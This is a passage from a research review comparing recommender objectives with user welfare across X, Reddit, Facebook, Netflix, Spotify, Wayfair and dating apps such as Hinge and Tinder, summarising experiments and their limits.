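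The one-sidedness may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with Agan and colleagues' work on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to people of their own race or religion and ranking by stated preference reduced it. The results may differ because people favour their own party deliberately but their own race unintentionally.

The simulation used only 20 tweets, about half of them from the engagement ranking, so there may have been too few civil tweets from the other side for participants to say they wanted any. A platform can choose from thousands of posts and might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

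### Whether X's feed matches its users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked about people's priorities in life instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as tradition, caring and pleasure. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their ranked "For You" feed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The ranking "amplifies" a value if posts from followed accounts are more likely to appear in the ranked feed when they express that value.

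The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with the order of those values in the feed. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
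| Values that users thought the ranking amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but the ranking favoured posts that fitted those values less well. Across all users, the correlation between their own values and the values the ranking amplified was −0.15. The ranking amplified rule-following, security and tradition, and demoted caring and dependability. Users in both parties thought the feed matched their values better than it did. When the team repeated the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The difference between the parties is therefore better established than the claim that the feed goes against everyone's values.

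Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. Users liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts Democrats replied to did not, on average, match theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's 2023 code gave one reply the weight of 27 likes. If all other engagement had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the total weight. A Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore cause the system to show her more of them.

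This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The labelled data on participants' own engagement contain 961 actions by 149 people, so a share of 6.8% would mean only about 65 replies. The posts with the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a ranking that favoured popular posts could also produce the gap between the parties, even if users' arguments had no effect on it. To separate the two explanations, X would have to lower the weight on replies for a random half of its users and see whether their feeds moved closer to their values. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test.

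A mismatch of values also does not show that users dislike the feed or are worse off with it. Someone who values caring above everything may still prefer to read about football after work. The study measured only how X selected posts from accounts that users followed. It left out posts that X added from accounts they didn't follow.

Press coverage of this study went further than the paper. Gault (2026), *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, and Bonk (2026), *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*, both refer to ragebait in their headlines, although the study measured values, not anger. Epstein told Gault that the work was observational and declined to speculate about why Democrats fared worse. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users engage more with content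 they disagree with, but the paper's figures for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, indicate the opposite.

If X's ranking fits people's values badly, they could choose the values used to rank their feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people do this in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. The order of posts in the resulting feeds was almost uncorrelated with X's order (a rank correlation of 0.06), and people could tell which feed was which, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. But people can recognise a feed without benefiting from it. According to Stanford HAI, Epstein also warned that such feeds might do little more than echo their users' tastes.

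### News quality on Reddit

Surveys measure what people want, but a recommender's objective may also affect the quality of the content they see. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) estimated this effect for Reddit's largest politics community, where people post and comment on news articles. The paper measured engagement by comments and quality by the credibility rating of an article's publisher.

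Popular posts rise to the top, and being at the top makes posts more popular, so it is hard to tell how much position matters. Moehring addressed this problem using Reddit's published code. The site ordered posts by a numerical score, so two posts with almost equal scores could be equally appealing but occupy different positions. By comparing posts just before and after one overtook another, Moehring found that moving from second place to first raised the number of comments by 43.6%. Moehring used this result to build a model of how active commenters choose articles, then simulated other ways of ordering the top 25 posts.

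| Ranking | Change in comments from Reddit's actual ranking | Share of the average user's comments on credible publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's actual ranking | 0 | 79.0% |
| Random order | −11.4% | About 79% |
| Most comments, same order for everyone | +20.8% | 79.9% |
| Most comments, personalised | +22.8% | 79.0% |
| Most comments on credible publishers | +16.6% | 90.0% |

Personalised engagement ranking left quality unchanged on average. But quality fell for 41.3% of users, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points, and rose slightly for most of the others. The users for whom it fell were mainly people who already commented on less credible publishers. Kalra found the same division with toxic posts in India.

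Moehring's alternative ranking keeps engagement in the objective but multiplies the predicted chance of a comment by 1 − λ when the publisher is not credible. With λ at 0.5, an article from such a publisher with a 0.04 chance of a comment is ranked as if the chance were 0.02. With λ at 1, these articles always rank below credible ones, and comments fall by 5.0% compared with personalised engagement ranking. A smaller λ reduces comments by 2.0% and raises the average user's credible share by 6.8 points, more than half of the possible gain. Engagement and quality are evidently linked loosely enough that a company can raise quality considerably while losing few comments.

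These results all come from a model that reorders posts Reddit's users had already voted into the top 25. Engagement ranking might do more damage with a less filtered pool. Comments are also an odd measure of what someone consumes, since about half of them were negative and a person who comments on a dubious article may be debunking it.

### What people would take to leave

A person can dislike many posts in a feed and still value the platform. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for money, and carried out some of the choices. The median user wanted $48 to give it up in 2016 and $38 in 2017. These are large sums for a free product, and economists who measure value by such prices conclude that social media benefits its users enormously.

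In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, some of which users spent with friends and family and some watching television. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy. Their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

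Before the experiment, the median participant asked for about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, even though giving it up made people slightly happier. That price may still have been reasonable, since Facebook can be useful for invitations and news that don't improve people's mood. But after a month away, people valued Facebook up to 14% less, and some weeks later they were using its mobile app 22% less than the control group. Habit or a bad forecast probably accounted for part of the original price, though most of it remained after the break.

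A larger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), found smaller effects. People who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, compared with people who left for only one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041. Participants in such experiments know that they have quit, and some may report feeling better because they expect to. The 2018 experiment also excluded people who wanted more than $102 to leave, who may have had the most to lose by leaving.

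The prices individuals put on a platform also don't capture the pressure to be where everyone else is. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested for this pressure among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while other students stayed, and then how much it would be worth to them if everyone left together.

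| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount students would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Active users who would be better off if the platform did not exist | 64% | 48% |

By the ordinary measure, these students gain $59 from TikTok, yet most of the users among them would prefer that it didn't exist. A company that looks at its users' behaviour can detect the gain but not this preference. A/B tests miss the preference too, because they change the product for one person at a time. College students may be unusually sensitive to being left out, so the result may not hold for a retired person who watches gardening videos.

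These experiments compare using a platform with not using it, so they can't isolate the effect of the platform's objective. Facebook without engagement ranking would still have notifications, invitations and other people's holiday photos. The X experiment did isolate the ranked feed and found no significant effect on life satisfaction, which suggests that ranking accounts for at most a modest part of any harm to well-being.

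The evidence is weaker still for teenagers, because nearly all the large deactivation experiments recruited adults. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, but a correlation that small could hide serious harm to a minority. The US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. Two findings give grounds for concern about slightly older people. The benefit of leaving Instagram in 2020 appeared mainly among women under 25, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that students' mental health worsened when Facebook reached their colleges between 2004 and 2006. Facebook had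 no ranked feed for most of that time, so comparison with other students is a likelier cause than ranking.

### When to believe what people say

Companies have long doubted stated preferences, partly because surveys cost more than click data and partly, according to Cunningham, because users often rate sensitive posts, including hate speech, fairly well when asked. Such posts also tend to bring people back, unlike clickbait. Companies like to cite users' preferences when they demote material that upsets advertisers, so they had reason to hope users would rate these posts poorly. That makes the finding more credible, although outsiders can't check the internal surveys behind it.

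It also fits the Twitter results better than it first appears to. Users wanted less hostility towards their own side, but the feed built from their answers kept posts attacking the other side. When people enjoy posts that hurt someone else, their survey answers and clicks both support showing those posts, so a company that wants to protect the target needs a reason other than its users' preferences.

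When users' survey answers conflict with their engagement, an answer given after reading a post usually deserves more trust than an ambiguous action, such as a reply, or an impulsive one, such as opening the comments under a hateful post.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind, and enjoyed it more. But after the second kind, they felt that they had spent their time better, and they were more willing to pay for the service and to use it again. If people act on those intentions, a company could gain customers by recommending what they ideally want, even if it loses clicks. However, the intentions are stated preferences too, and may not predict whether people will pay or return.

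Survey answers are less trustworthy when the question is general and one answer is more flattering. *Alexandria* (2025) let people turn values up or down in their own feeds, and "Knowledge, informativeness" was among the values they most often turned up, at 72.3%. Few people would admit to wanting less of it. But participants also gave "Cheerful" a higher average weight than "Quality of Content", so they were not merely trying to look serious. People have less room to idealise themselves when they are asked about one tweet they have just read.

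Some behaviour, such as setting a limit on one's own phone use, is as deliberate as any survey answer. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave people an app that let them set daily limits, and their phone use fell by about 16%. Someone who sets a limit gives the platform information that her scrolling doesn't, and she accepts a restriction on her own use to do so. From this and related evidence, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. By that estimate, most use is not a lapse of self-control, so a company that ignored behaviour altogether would lose a lot of good information.

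People's preferences are probably most trustworthy after they have tried the alternatives. Most users have never spent a month with a differently ranked feed, so their opinions of one are guesses, and they may prefer their current feed out of habit. A platform could give people several weeks with each of two feeds, in random order, and then make them choose one, with no default. This experiment still wouldn't measure the effect on people insulted by the posts that users like, or whether users would prefer that everyone left the platform together.

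## Experiments in streaming, music and shopping

On social feeds, people often engage with things other than what they say they want. This gap might be smaller when someone is choosing a film or a sofa, although the recommenders' objectives are similar. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), Netflix tunes its recommender to increase signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which serve as proxies for whether members stay subscribed. Spotify has tested podcast recommendations designed only to increase podcast listening, and a shop can use sales as its objective. None of these objectives includes whether people found what they chose worthwhile.

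### How much viewing recommendations add

About 80% of viewing hours on Netflix come from recommendations, but this says little about their value, because many viewers would have searched for the same title if it hadn't been on their homepage. To separate the two, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a model of what people choose. Most of the team worked for Netflix. On any day, a user in the model watches one of about 7,000 titles or nothing at all, and picks whichever option has the most appeal:

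appeal of a title = fit with the user's tastes + bonus if recommended + chance

The model infers a user's tastes from what they have watched. The bonus depends on where the title appears, such as in the large banner at the top of the homepage or among the first 25 titles.

Netflix recommends titles it expects people to like, and these would do well anyway, so the effect of recommending them is hard to isolate. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore used the variation in recommendations that remains after accounting for what the system knows about each user. This variation comes partly from recommendations that Netflix randomizes in order to learn. They fitted their model to 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025. They checked it against an experiment in which Netflix showed some categories more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. The predicted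 changes in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

The table shows the model's predicted effects of replacing Netflix's recommender with a simpler one. Engagement is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the titles' squared shares of viewing, so it is higher when a few hits account for most viewing.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
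|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, a personalised method of the kind Netflix used around 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Popular titles do only slightly better than random ones, so most of the gain comes from matching titles to people. The 4% may overstate the current system's advantage, because the older method in the comparison was a basic, untuned version. However, users would probably come to trust worse recommendations less, which would make all three losses larger.

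Zielnicki and colleagues also ask why a user who gets a recommendation is so much likelier to watch the title than an average user who doesn't. About 51% of that gap would exist without the recommendation, because Netflix picked people who were already likelier to watch the title. Another 7% comes from the effect that a recommendation has on anybody, and 42% from the stronger response of the people Netflix picked, so good targeting contributes about six times as much as exposure. Showing a title to an average user roughly triples the chance of a play, but from a very low level.

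The model gives a title the same bonus for every user, so users' responses can differ only because of their tastes and the other titles on offer. If someone watches whatever is in the banner, good or bad, the model would wrongly attribute this to their tastes.

Zielnicki and colleagues do not convert these results into an estimate of benefit to users. They expect higher retention to reflect greater welfare, but their model measures choices, and a recommendation can change a choice for several reasons. It might save someone twenty minutes of scrolling, or it might tempt someone who had meant to go to bed. Both count as a play, and the model's alternative, watching nothing on Netflix, includes any other activity, such as sleeping or watching YouTube.

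### Better recommendations and less popular titles

A recommender that counts plays might push hits, since hits are what people play. Aridor and colleagues tested this in a 60-day holdout in early 2025 with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the others received every improvement Netflix made during the test. Netflix designed none of these changes to promote less popular titles.

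| Effect of two months of improvements | Change |
|---|---|
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |

The most popular 5% of titles lost some of their share of viewing. Nearly all of that lost share went to the next 45%, and the bottom half of the catalogue hardly gained.

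Aridor and colleagues' explanation is that a recommender suggests hits when it has little evidence of what a user would like. For example, a user might love a Danish crime series that few people have seen. The system has little evidence for the match, so it suggests a popular show instead, and the user watches nothing. A better algorithm can detect the match from the same records. It adds little for hits, which already reach the people who like them, or for the most obscure titles, which have too few viewers for it to learn much.

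Better predictions served the objective and also increased variety, which the objective did not include. The rarest tastes remain an exception, much as in Besbes and colleagues' model, where a platform that measures success by the number of picks neglects them.

It is less clear that people enjoyed themselves more. They watched on more days as well as for longer, which is a good sign by the test that follows from Kleinberg and colleagues' model. They also watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) on the first day, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But the proportion of plays that reached half an hour and the proportion that earned a positive rating both fell slightly. Time per title fell by about 0.8%, judging by the figures in the table.

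This could simply mean that people tried some titles they would otherwise have skipped. Aridor and colleagues found that the more titles people play, the worse the later ones suit them, but could not establish whether the newly played titles were better or worse than the old ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people found more to watch, but only weak evidence that what they found was better. The effect on any one person was also tiny. For someone who watches every other day, a 0.21% increase is one extra evening in about two and a half years, although a company makes such improvements continually.

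### Narrower listening on Spotify

Choices can become less concentrated across a whole audience without becoming more varied for each person, because a service could steer each user towards a different narrow range of items. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports an experiment in which something like this happened. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" to 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never listened to a podcast on the service. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country, and the treatment group saw podcasts that a model had chosen, mainly based on their music listening.

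Holtz and colleagues measured variety by how evenly a person's listening was spread over 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. The measure, called Shannon entropy, is

variety = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

where each s is one category's share of the person's listening. It is 0 for someone who hears only true crime, 0.69 for someone who divides the time equally between two categories, and 1.39 for four.

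| Effect of personalised recommendations | Change |
|---|---|
| Users who listened to any podcast | +36.3% |
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| Variety, among people who listened | −11.5% |
| Difference between one listener's categories and the average | +6.0% |
| Variety, counting people who heard no podcast as 0 | +21.2% |

The third and last rows have opposite signs because personalisation turned many non-listeners into listeners, and someone who listens to one podcast in two categories counts as having more variety than someone who listens to none. Holtz and colleagues estimate that variety fell by 11.3% among people who would have listened under either system, so changes in who listened don't explain the narrowing. These people also listened to slightly fewer podcasts, so the whole increase in listening came from people who would not otherwise have listened.

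Holtz and colleagues do not judge whether the narrowing harmed anyone, and their results give little reason to think it did. By this measure, a person who finds one gardening podcast she loves has narrower tastes than someone who tries and abandons three shows from the charts. The measure also depends on how podcasters label their work. A person who listens to a single podcast scores 1.39 if it has four category labels and 0 if it has one, so part of the fall in scores might come from recommending podcasts with fewer labels.

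The case for harm rests on earlier research at Spotify, which found that people whose listening was more varied were less likely to leave and more likely to start paying. Zielnicki and colleagues cite the same research as a reason to value variety at Netflix. But the research found only a correlation, and keen listeners may both explore more and stay longer. Concern is better justified for news, because a person might want to hear several views without ever choosing them. However, the experiment recorded only categories, not political slant.

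Recommendations also affected what people looked for on their own. Podcast listening from other parts of the app rose by 10.5%, and became 3.3% less varied among those who listened there. These effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended. This is reassuring about two weeks of personalisation, but it doesn't show what happens over years, especially as the shelf disappeared once a user played or followed a podcast.

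### What shoppers send back

Disappointed customers can return a product, which gives shops a sign of regret that streaming services lack. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) studies Wayfair, an American website that sells furniture on behalf of other companies. From January 2020 to December 2021, Wayfair showed personalised rankings to some of 9 million customers and the same bestseller lists to the rest. The table combines results from the paper with others from Korganbekova's slides on the experiment.

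| Personalised rankings compared with bestsellers | Change |
|---|---|
| Purchases | +1.4% |
| Time before buying | −2 days |
| Chance of returning a purchase | −10% |
| Chance of buying again in the same category | +2.3% |
| Price paid | +0.5% |
| Wayfair's revenue | +2% |
| Wayfair's profit | +1.3% |

The fall in returns is some of the best evidence that an objective based on behaviour can serve users, because returns reflect what people thought of a product after using it. They probably capture only serious disappointments, since few people return furniture that is just mediocre. Customers also paid slightly more, which could mean that they bought better furniture or that the recommendations steered them somewhat towards expensive items. Steering for profit can't have been the main effect, since profit rose by less than revenue.

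Returns don't show how much the benefit is worth. Economists measure that with *consumer surplus*, which is what a product is worth to the buyer minus its price and, in models of search, the effort of finding it. If a chair is worth $300 to someone who pays $250 and would have paid $10 to avoid the search, the surplus is $40. What a product is worth to a buyer can't be observed directly, so Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, inferred it with a model of how shoppers search. Their data came from another large randomised comparison of personalised and bestseller rankings, which Zielnicki and colleagues say was also at Wayfair.

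Donnelly and colleagues also used the model to work out what the retailer was trying to maximise, and found that its algorithm put some weight on profitability as well as on what suited the customer. Personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially compared with the bestseller list. They suggest that a retailer may have a selfish reason to serve its customers well, since it wants them to come back.

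In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) summarize the research and point out that the gains were uneven. In Korganbekova and Zuber's simulations, estimated consumer welfare falls from $25 to $20 if browsers let the shop remember only seven days of a customer's history. The simulations suggest that the largest losses fall on people who care most about price and people who find searching a burden, who either give up sooner or buy something that suits them less.

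Personalised rankings affected browsing differently in the two Wayfair studies. Shoppers searched more in Donnelly and colleagues' data but scrolled past 83 fewer products in Korganbekova's. They may have opened more product pages while scrolling less, or the two study periods may have differed. Purchases rose in both studies, so the amount of browsing is evidently a poor guide to whether a ranking is good.

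Neither experiment could detect a change in prices caused by personalised ranking. A seller whose chairs are shown to the people who like them most can charge more, and would raise the price for everyone. Customers in both groups of an experiment see the same prices, so comparing the groups would not show any such increase.

### Paying for what one gets

These results are kinder to engagement-like objectives than most of those from social feeds. The settings differ in several ways that might explain it.

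| | Social feed | Streaming by subscription | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Advertisers | Subscribers | Buyers, plus sellers who pay for prominence |
| How a dissatisfied user can respond | Visit less | Cancel | Return the product or shop elsewhere |
| Others affected | People whom posts insult or mislead | Makers of films and podcasts | Sellers, and other shoppers through prices |
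| Supply | Posts by almost anyone | A licensed catalogue, or podcasts from many producers | Goods from many sellers |

The most obvious difference is that subscribers pay, and those who feel that the service wastes their evenings can cancel. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' model, subscriptions can remove the incentive to show harmful content.

Autoplay shows the weakness of this explanation. Suppose the next episode starts automatically and a viewer who had planned to stop watches two more. She pays the same fee, the service records more hours, and she won't cancel over it if she likes the rest of the catalogue. Her decision to keep subscribing depends on the whole service, so it can't reveal one bad feature in a good product. The Netflix studies did not test autoplay. Their main results concern which title people start, a choice that is more likely to be deliberate than continuing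 to watch when an episode ends at midnight.

Sponsored placement is a similar problem for shops, because sellers can pay for a higher position than their products deserve. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024) describes a field experiment at an online marketplace in which relevance, measured by number of purchases, traded off against revenue. The conflict exists without sponsorship too. Compiani (2023) shows that a platform seeking short-run revenue should favour high-margin products, which are not necessarily the ones customers most want to find.

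The conflict seems to be fairly mild, however, perhaps because a high-margin product earns nothing unless somebody buys it. Using a model of search, Greminger (2022) finds that rankings designed for revenue often make consumers better off too, and are only slightly worse for them than the ranking that is best for consumers. Compiani uses data from the travel site Expedia to find a ranking that would increase both revenue and consumer surplus compared with Expedia's own. Even advertising may be useful in moderation. In a field experiment by Kinshuk Jerath and colleagues, summarised by Columbia Business School, the right amount of advertising on a shopping site benefited both the marketplace and its customers.

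### Other people and the supply of items

Streaming also seems less likely than social media to harm people other than the user. An insulting post can hurt its target while entertaining its readers, but a bad film mostly wastes its viewers' time. An experiment that measures only users therefore probably misses less in streaming. Podcasts are a partial exception, since Spotify's categories included news, politics and health, and a listener who believes bad medical advice may pass it on.

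Recommendations in online shops affect sellers as well as shoppers. Personalisation at Wayfair made products from smaller and more specialised sellers 15% more likely to appear at the top of the page than under bestseller rankings. Larger sellers must have lost some of those places. This differs from harm to the target of a hateful post because shoppers gained too, but it is still a large effect on people whom customer surveys would never reach.

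Curation may matter as much as payment. Netflix licenses or commissions everything in its catalogue, so large gaps between engagement and user welfare are probably rarer there than on a social feed. Recommending random titles would reduce Netflix's engagement by 16%, while a loosely random feed reduced time on India's TipTop by 35%. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the Netflix figure comes from a model and measures days rather than time spent, and people on Netflix can still search or continue a series.

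The podcast experiment fits this explanation less well, because the supply of podcasts is much more open and personalised recommendations still had no obvious ill effect. But Holtz and colleagues measured only listening. A curated catalogue can also adapt to the objective over time. A service has a reason to commission cheap niche programmes if many shows each find a small audience, and to spend heavily on a few if audiences gather around hits. The experiments lasted two weeks at Spotify and two months at Netflix, which is too short to see how the objective changes what gets made.

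Some of the contrast with social feeds may also come from what researchers measured. Experiments on feeds measured anger, loneliness, depression and hostility to political opponents, and some found harm, while the streaming experiments measured plays, hours and ratings. No one asked the people who watched more Netflix whether they slept less or wished they had stopped earlier, so extra viewing that harmed them in these ways would still have counted as a success.

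## Dating and job platforms: when matches stand in for relationships and work

Retention is even harder to interpret for dating apps than for feeds, because a person who cancels a dating app may have found a partner, whereas someone who cancels a streaming subscription is probably dissatisfied. Apps can also count likes, matches and messages, but these don't establish whether a user has found a partner. Justin McLeod, the founder of the dating app Hinge, told VentureBeat that most matches never turn into dates.

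A dating company can also lose money when its users find partners. Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and other apps, had 14.2 million paying users in 2025, who each paid an average of about $20 a month (Match Group, *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y*, 2026). If two of them meet and cancel, the company loses about $40 a month, though it may gain some of their single friends as users.

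### When both people have to say yes

To produce matches, an app has to predict both people's choices, as in the earlier example of Chris and Dana. It also has to avoid crowding, where popular people get more likes than they have time to look at.

Suppose an app has 100 places to show a profile this week and gives them all to Alex. Half of the people who see Alex send a like. Alex looks at three likes a day, or 21 a week, and returns one in ten. If the app shows Alex only 42 times, Alex still gets 21 likes, which is as many as Alex can look at. The other 58 places can go to less popular people, who get a like three times in ten and return one like in five.

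| | Likes | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Alex shown 100 times | 50 | 2.1 |
| Alex shown 42 times, less popular people 58 times | 38.4 | 5.6 |

An app that ranked profiles by likes would choose the first arrangement, although the second produces more than twice as many matches.

Crowding gets worse when people agree about who is attractive. *MODE* (2026), which proposes a new method of two-sided recommendation, represents this in simulated markets with a simple formula:

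appeal of one person to another = (1 − λ) × individual taste + λ × general popularity

The parameter λ describes how similar people's preferences are, from everyone having different favourites at 0 to everyone having the same ones at 1. The new method produces more expected matches than the simpler methods in the comparison, especially when λ is large. However, the comparison still measures performance by the expected number of matches.

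A count of matches leaves out the effort users spend finding them. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (2019) describes a model by Kanoria and Saban in which looking through profiles takes effort and both people must approve a match. In this model, an app can sometimes make its users better off overall by letting only one side search, so giving everyone more choice can leave people worse off.

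### More matches in Houston

In *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) tested a two-sided algorithm on a large American dating app whose main objective was the number of matches. The app had about 800,000 active users and showed each of them three to nine profiles a day, usually three. The algorithm considered how likely each person was to like the other, how often each logged in, and their recent matches. The researchers included recent matches because they had found that each additional match made a user at least 3% less likely to like the next profile.

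For a week in August 2020, every user in Houston received profiles from the new algorithm, while Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth kept the old one. When users in the same city are split into groups, a change for one group also affects the people they might match with. Testing whole cities avoids this problem.

| | Week before | Week of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles shown in Houston | 27,796 | 27,337 |
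| Likes in Houston | 11,083 | 10,091 |
| Matches in Houston | 704 | 890 |
| Matches in Austin | 901 | 836 |
| Matches in Dallas–Fort Worth | 1,113 | 1,168 |

Rios and colleagues estimate that the algorithm raised matches by 27%, after allowing for changes in the other two cities. A second test, in Austin, also found a large increase. The full effect could be larger, since the app's business rules let the algorithm choose only 38% of the profiles in Houston. Likes fell by 9%, so a company that judged the change by likes would have rejected it.

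The increase in matches came from new likes, since matches from likes sent before the test week fell slightly, from 415 to 403. This suggests that the algorithm wasn't using up a stock of old likes, which was a concern because it gave priority to showing people the profiles of those who had already liked them. But a week is a short test, and the reported results don't go beyond matches.

The algorithm's treatment of people with recent matches shows what the objective leaves out. Someone who has just matched may send fewer likes because she is busy writing to that match. If the app's objective were relationships, it might do best to leave her alone. But in simulations the algorithm keeps her rate of liking steady, partly by showing her more attractive profiles as her matches accumulate. That raises the number of matches, but it could also distract her from a promising one. The experiment can't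 show whether this happened.

### Popularity and who gets the matches

Celdir, Cho and Hwang argue in *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* that recommending everyone equally often, which might seem to be the answer to crowding, can backfire. On the platform they studied, more popular users were significantly more likely to be recommended. They modelled the platform's recommendations and users' responses as a three-stage game, then checked the results in simulations that used a model of real users' behaviour.

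Recommendations that maximise revenue disadvantage unpopular users more than those that maximise matches, but the two aims don't necessarily conflict. When users can easily handle incoming messages, removing the bias against unpopular users altogether reduces both revenue and matches, because popular users attract interest and can still respond to it. Popular users lose this advantage once they are "out of reach", like Alex, who has 50 admirers but time for only 21.

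This is evidence against the idea that a dating company can make money only by preventing matches. It's weaker evidence that users as a whole are better off, because the total number of matches doesn't show who gets them. Ten matches for one person count the same as one match for each of ten people, although the first match is probably worth much more than the tenth to somebody who wants one partner. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, the researchers want platforms to be more open about their algorithms and call for more work on balancing revenue with users' satisfaction.

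Tinder now tracks something closer to a fair share. It counts "Sparks", the users in what Match Group calls six-way conversations, presumably meaning six messages back and forth. "Sparks Coverage" is the percentage of users who have such a conversation. Coverage rose by 4% in the year to December 2025, and Match Group's *Tinder Y/Y DAU and MAU Trends Improve as Turnaround Gains Momentum* (2026) describes it as broadly stable between the first and second quarters of 2026.

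On an earnings call, Match Group described Sparks as "a strong proxy for real connection", according to a transcript from Intrinsic Alpha. A conversation is better evidence of connection than a match, but the metric would miss two people who arrange to meet after four messages and count two who chat for a month and never meet. Match Group's February release nevertheless lists the rise in Sparks coverage as an improvement in "real-world outcomes".

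### Asking about the date

In 2018 Hinge introduced "We Met", which asks users a few days after they exchange phone numbers whether they met, whether they enjoyed the date and whether they plan to meet again. According to Hinge's *What is We Met*, the company uses the answers to improve its recommendations and never shows them to the other person.

In early tests, 90% of members described their first dates as great and 72% wanted a second, according to Engadget (2018). These figures probably overstate the app's success, because they leave out matches who never exchanged numbers, and people may be less likely to answer after a bad date. They also include no baseline for the app's recommendations, such as random profiles or a friend's suggestion.

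Hinge reports that in 2024, likes on written answers in a profile were 47% more likely to lead to a date than likes on photos. A ranking that treated all likes equally would miss this difference. The written answers may not cause the extra dates, since people who take the time to read them may already be keener to meet.

Even so, Hinge often reports success in terms of earlier steps. The company once announced that people were eight times as likely to go on dates with its "Most Compatible" suggestions as with its other recommendations, but an essay published by Harvard D3 shows that it counted an exchange of phone numbers as a date. In *Evolving Together* (2025), Hinge reported a double-digit percentage rise in matches from its new recommendation algorithm. It may have measured dates too, but it didn't publish an effect on them.

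An app that asks users about their dates could also ask people who delete their accounts whether they have found a partner, and ask again after a year. Many wouldn't answer, and some would be wrong about whether the relationship would last, but the company could begin to distinguish the users it had helped from those who had given up.

### Do apps gain from keeping people single?

Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". In February 2024, six users sued its owner, Match Group, alleging that it designs its apps to be addictive to keep people using them and sell expensive subscriptions (Fortune, 2024). According to Law360's *Oksayan et al v. MatchGroup, Inc* (2024), Match Group called the allegations "preposterous" and argued that the users had agreed to arbitration when they opened their accounts.

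A magistrate judge sent the dispute to arbitration in December 2024 (Whitford, 2024, *Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says*). According to Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024), the court paused the collective case, and users would have to bring their claims individually. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true. Arbitration is usually private, so it may never produce much public evidence.

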